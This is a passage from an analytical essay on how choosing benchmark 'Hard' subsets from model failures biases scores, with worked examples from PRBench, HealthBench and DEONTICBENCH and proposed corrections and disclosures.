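Human review is easier to add to an existing procedure than human measures of difficulty. For *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) collected 6,232 tasks that require applying written rules, such as working out a tax bill or an airline baggage fee. They had three models (o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each try twice to write a program that solved each task, and marked a task as potentially hard if any of the six attempts failed. People then removed noisy and ambiguous cases and kept the ones they considered truly challenging.

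The first filter is very loose. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, at least one of six independent attempts will fail 47% of the time. The reviewers therefore had to separate hard tasks from faulty ones and from ordinary ones with one chance failure. Dou and colleagues kept some of the validated tasks for testing and returned the rest to the training data. The five hard sets have 28 to 80 tasks each, and many scores have margins of error of 15 points or more.

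The review doesn't address the problem of testing models on tasks they helped to choose. Dou and colleagues test the three selecting models on the hard sets, along with other models, using five kinds of task and three ways of prompting. GPT-5.1, which had no part in the selection, beats GPT-5.2, one of the selecting models, in 12 of the 15 combinations. The average lead is about 9 points.

Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger general reasoning doesn't directly carry over to their benchmark. It may also be because GPT-5.2's failures helped determine which tasks entered the hard sets, while GPT-5.1's didn't. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The margins of error are wide, and o3, whose scores were also used to select tasks, has the best score on the tax calculations among the eight general-purpose models, at 44.4%. Since the main results cover only the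 hard sets, the simplest check would be to compare GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the full benchmark. If GPT-5.2 leads there, selection becomes the more likely explanation.

### What each correction removes

No single correction fixes all four problems, so a careful team would combine several. For example, leave-one-out scores and a check by human reviewers handle self-inclusion and most faulty items without a second run.

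| Correction | Self-inclusion | Run noise | Panel dependence | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the model | Removed | The model's own luck no longer affects its items | Remains, including relatives | Remain |
| Leave out the developer | Removed | Same as above | Reduced for models from the same company | Remain |
| Score a fresh run | Reduced, but lasting weaknesses remain | Removed if the runs are independent | Remains | Remain |
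| Use a separate panel | Removed for the models reported | The reported models' luck no longer affects the items | Remains | Remain |
| Measure difficulty on people | Removed | Removed from the selection | Replaced by dependence on the people tested | Remain |
| Construct hard items | Removed if no tested model's failures guide the work | Removed from the selection | Replaced by dependence on the writer or generator | Remain, and new ones are possible |
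| Add human review | Remains | Reduced if reviewers drop easy items | Remains | Reduced |

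## How to read a frontier model's score on a hard subset

Developers usually publish Hard scores without correcting for selection, so readers have to work out how much the selection matters, which depends on the claim the score is used to support.

### "Frontier models still fail here"

Scale AI concluded from PRBench that frontier models "are not ready for prime-time in law and finance". The Hard scores of 0.39 and 0.37 can't support this conclusion alone, because the rule for choosing the questions guarantees that the panel's average on them is low. A reader also needs GPT-5 Pro's scores of about 0.50 on the full set and 0.63 on the standard part.

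Self-inclusion accounts for only about one point of the Hard score. It is less clear how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score a model could ever close. The outside experts rejected 6.1% of PRBench's grading criteria. The median finance question has 16 criteria, so that is about one per typical question. If Hard contains half of all the criteria, the experts rejected at most about 12% of those in Hard. Akyürek and colleagues report one agreement rate for the whole benchmark, but not a separate rate for Hard, which would show whether rejected criteria are more common there.

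Whether models are "ready" for professional work also depends on how professionals would score on the same questions, which Scale AI doesn't report in its announcement. OpenAI measured this for *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of tasks that clinicians bring to AI models. Physicians in the relevant specialty answered every task with web access and no time limit, and the best AI system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, scored higher than they did. Without this comparison, a low score may only mean that the rubric requires more than most professionals would write.

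### PRBench Hard after a year

The 0.39 and 0.37 figures date from November 2025, so every model released in 2026 is outside the panel behind them. That panel included GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning and Kimi K2 Thinking.

As of December 2026, Scale AI still states on its legal leaderboard that top models "fail to breach a 0.40 score" on the Hard subset, and lists the same three leaders as a year earlier. The table below is up to date but covers the full legal set, on which nineteen models now beat GPT-5 Pro's 49.9% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 leads with 61.2%.

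Muse Spark 1.3 has probably passed 0.40 on Hard too. If it hadn't, its score on the standard part would have to be at least

$$2 \times 0.612 - 0.40 = 0.82,$$

compared with GPT-5 Pro's 0.63. It would then have gained about 20 points on the standard part and at most 3 on Hard. If it gained equally on both halves, its Hard score would be about 0.48.

The judge is still o4-mini. GPT-5 Pro's score is the same as on Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* page from early 2026, so Scale AI apparently didn't rerun the older models. But GPT-5 and o3 ran at "high" reasoning effort and most of the new models ran at "xhigh", so the extra effort may explain some of the rise in scores.

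Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1% on the full legal set, compared with 49.0% for GPT-5. Answer length could explain the difference, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria and Scale AI doesn't mention adjusting for length.

Two research teams used the Hard questions in 2026. *PoTRE* (2026) tests a system in which several agents, all running a DeepSeek model, work on a question in parallel before a final step combines their reasoning. On Finance Hard, the combined system scored 0.350 and the best single agent 0.305. Question selection can't explain much of this gain, because both scores come from the same model. But combining several lines of reasoning may cover more of a rubric's criteria, which would raise the score even if the reasoning were no better. Both scores are below GPT-5 Pro's record of 0.39.

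*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that Thomson Reuters trained for legal, tax and news work. The paper uses the 250 Legal Hard questions with o4-mini as judge and the official grading template, so its setup closely matches the original. But its headline table groups benchmarks into broad categories such as "Reasoning" and "Human Queries", so those figures can't be compared with the original 0.37.

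### "Model A beats model B"

GPT-5 Pro scores 0.37 on Legal Hard and GPT-5 scores 0.36. Both were on the panel, so selection gives neither an obvious advantage, but a gap of 0.01 is too small to rank them. GPT-5 scored 0.377 on the same questions in a single run that Akyürek and colleagues made for a different comparison.

The published intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty. Scale AI gives GPT-5's full legal score as 48.96 ± 0.03, which can only describe how much the score varied between runs. A different set of 500 legal questions would change the score far more. If scores on individual Hard questions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of 250 questions alone adds a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Comparing two models question by question would remove part of this uncertainty.

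Tools can reverse the order. Akyürek and colleagues ran some of the panel on Hard with and without web search, once per setting:

| Legal Hard | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.377 | 0.383 |
| o3 | 0.352 | 0.398 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.325 | 0.374 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.297 | 0.255 |

If only one of the two models was on the panel, that model is at a disadvantage, and leave-one-out scoring removes the part of the disadvantage caused by its own answers. If neither model was on the panel, differences in how testers ran them can still shift their scores by more than the lead.

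HealthBench Hard, for example, consists of 1,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 items, on which models had a low average score, "often near zero" according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark "beat all rival models" on it with 42.8%. GPT-5.4 was second with 40.1%, according to *Life After Llama*. Both models are newer than the subset, so neither was among the models whose scores were used to select its items.

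Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that each model had one attempt per question and that GPT-4.1 judged the answers. For rival models, Meta used the higher of the developer's published score and Meta's own measurement. If item scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, an unpaired difference between two models on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than Muse Spark's 2.7-point lead.

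The bigger problem is that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 30.3% on the same subset, almost 10 points lower. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ from earlier figures. Reasoning effort or the judge may have differed too. To show that Muse Spark is better, one team would have to run both models under the same conditions and compare them question by question.

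### "The new model has improved"

In the notes to an interview with OpenAI's Karan Singhal, The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence* describes progress on HealthBench Hard from 0% for GPT-4o to 40%. The improvement is real, but the subset makes it look larger than it was on the rest of the benchmark. The last column below is calculated from the scores that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models and, for GPT-5, from the GPT-5.6 card:

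| Model | All 5,000 items | Hard 1,000 | Other 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 50.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 50.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 64.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 41.6 | 68.5 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the score rose by about 42 points on HealthBench Hard and 28 on the other items. GPT-4o scored zero on Hard but may still have given useful answers. Like PRBench, HealthBench subtracts penalties and has a floor at zero, so the penalties may have cancelled out the points GPT-4o earned.

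The table also shows a possible gain from selection. o1 and gpt-oss-20b are practically tied on the other 4,000 items, but gpt-oss-20b is 2.9 points ahead on Hard. OpenAI released o1 before HealthBench and gpt-oss-20b after it, so only o1 could have been on the panel. With a panel of ten, a cut at the lowest fifth and the illustrative standard deviations of 0.2 from the earlier formula, including a model in the panel would lower its score by 2.7 points, which is close to the observed gap. However, gpt-oss-20b may simply be better at these questions.

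Comparing newer models with each other avoids this problem but not the effect of answer length. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores in the GPT-5.6 card for length. The score for a 2,000-character answer stays the same. On HealthBench Hard, the adjustment subtracts 3.92 points for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
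|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 41.6 | 30.3 | 33.8 | 31.1 |
| Average length on Hard, characters | 2,880 | 2,161 | 2,289 | 1,751 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 34.7 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 57.7 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 46.2 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be 10.5 points worse than GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard, but the difference is only 1.6 points after the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol is 14.3 points better. Someone who saw only the Hard scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had made no progress on health questions since GPT-5.

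OpenAI's explanation is that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, where the remaining differences between them are mostly measurement noise. If this is also true of the Hard subset, much of its apparent headroom of more than 60 points is unattainable. Auditing its 1,000 items would help settle this.

OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking further progress, but its items were also chosen partly based on model failures. From a pool of 15,079 examples, OpenAI selected a set in which examples that were difficult for its recent models were about 3.5 times as common as in the pool. This lowers those models' scores, so later models' gains over them could partly come from the selection. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its private tests, which supports a real improvement. A more direct check would be to run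 the old and new models on a random sample of the original pool.

A good way to test for improvement is to run a model and the one it was trained from with the same prompts and grading, as Chen and colleagues did. They built Thomson-1.0-Large by further training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B. Thomson averaged 78.4% over the legal categories, compared with 73.3% for Qwen. Both models are newer than the panel of models used to choose PRBench's Hard questions, so neither one's answers affected the selection.

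### "This ability is out of reach"

A Hard label records which items one panel failed on a certain date, with certain settings. A different prompt alone can change the result. On the hard set of airline baggage tasks in DEONTICBENCH, Dou and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 1.7% with only the instructions and 41.5% when the prompt also included worked examples. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model couldn't apply baggage rules.

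Tasks that one model fails may be tasks that another model can already do. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives results on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test on which the first Muse Spark scored 0%. A hard subset made up of the tasks that the first Muse Spark failed would therefore include the whole test, even though Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 26.0%.

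The date matters because models improve quickly. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the first Muse Spark scored 65.4%. The next version, which Meta released three months later, scored 92.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

### Scores used as evidence of safety

AI developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and a low score can support a decision to release a model. If the model was on the panel that chose the test items, selection lowers its score and makes it look less capable than it is. In the earlier five-model example, the panel models scored 28.6% and an equally able outside model scored 43.1%. If developers set a safety limit of 40%, they would pass the panel models but not the outside one.

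For this purpose, a developer should report the score on the full set and give the model every reasonable advantage, including tools and several attempts. It should also make sure that a low score reflects inability rather than refusal. Meta does this by testing a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training, and treats that version's results as an upper bound on what the released model can do.

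Selection can also make a new model look safer than earlier ones when it isn't. OpenAI tests for disallowed content, such as harassment, with difficult conversations built around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". Those models are at a disadvantage on this test, so a new model with the same underlying failure rate would tend to score better. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 models perform about as well as earlier ones in nearly every category, but given this bias, they could be slightly worse.

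OpenAI acknowledges that the error rates on these conversations don't represent normal use. It therefore ran a second test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.5 had taken part in. OpenAI replaced the last reply in each conversation with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol, used a program to label the violations, and compared the results with the same simulation for GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. This comparison uses a roughly representative sample, so it is a better test of whether the new model is safer in everyday use.

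### Frozen and re-selected subsets

As models improve, a team can keep the same Hard items or choose new ones. Suppose a legal benchmark has 100 questions in each of four areas, and Hard is the half with the lowest scores. These invented figures are average scores:

| Area | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 20 | 80 |
| Contracts | 40 | 50 |
| Employment | 60 | 60 |
| Court procedure | 80 | 90 |

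In 2025, Hard consists of tax and contracts, and the models score 30 on it. If the team freezes the subset, the 2026 models score 65. The two scores are comparable because the questions are the same, but tax is no longer hard, so the subset is no longer the most difficult half of the benchmark. The 35-point gain also exaggerates overall progress, since the score on the full set rose only 20 points, from 50 to 70.

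If the team chooses the Hard subset again in 2026, it consists of contracts and employment, and the new models score 55. The subset is hard again, but the change from 30 to 55 doesn't measure progress because the two scores come from different questions. The 2025 models scored 50 on contracts and employment, so the improvement on the new Hard subset is 5 points.

A team that changes the subset should therefore run some older models on the new one. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives scores for eight of its models on both the old HealthBench sets and HealthBench Professional. Meta's two Muse Spark reports are harder to compare. In April, Meta reported a score of 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In July, it reported a score on HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as the judge and an adjustment for length, so readers can't tell from the April score whether the July score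 is an improvement.

Some benchmarks replace their items on a schedule, whether or not models fail them. Snorkel AI describes such a system for Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. About every six months, private tasks move into the public set and old public tasks are retired, while the official leaderboard uses only private tasks. This makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers, but comparing scores across versions still requires shared tasks or rerunning older models.

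### What a benchmark paper should disclose

PRBench's paper already gives the selection rule, the number of runs and the full-set scores. For a reader to judge a Hard score properly, a paper should include:

- the name and version of every model on the panel, with a mark beside those models in the results table
- the dates when the team ran the panel and froze the subset, and any later changes to the items
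- the exact selection rule, including the cut-off, the weight of each model and the treatment of ties
- the number of runs, the settings and judge for each model, and whether the team used the same answers for selection and scoring
- the results of an item audit that covers both the hard subset and the standard part
- every model's score on the full set beside its Hard score, and preferably the whole score matrix, so that others can calculate leave-one-out scores
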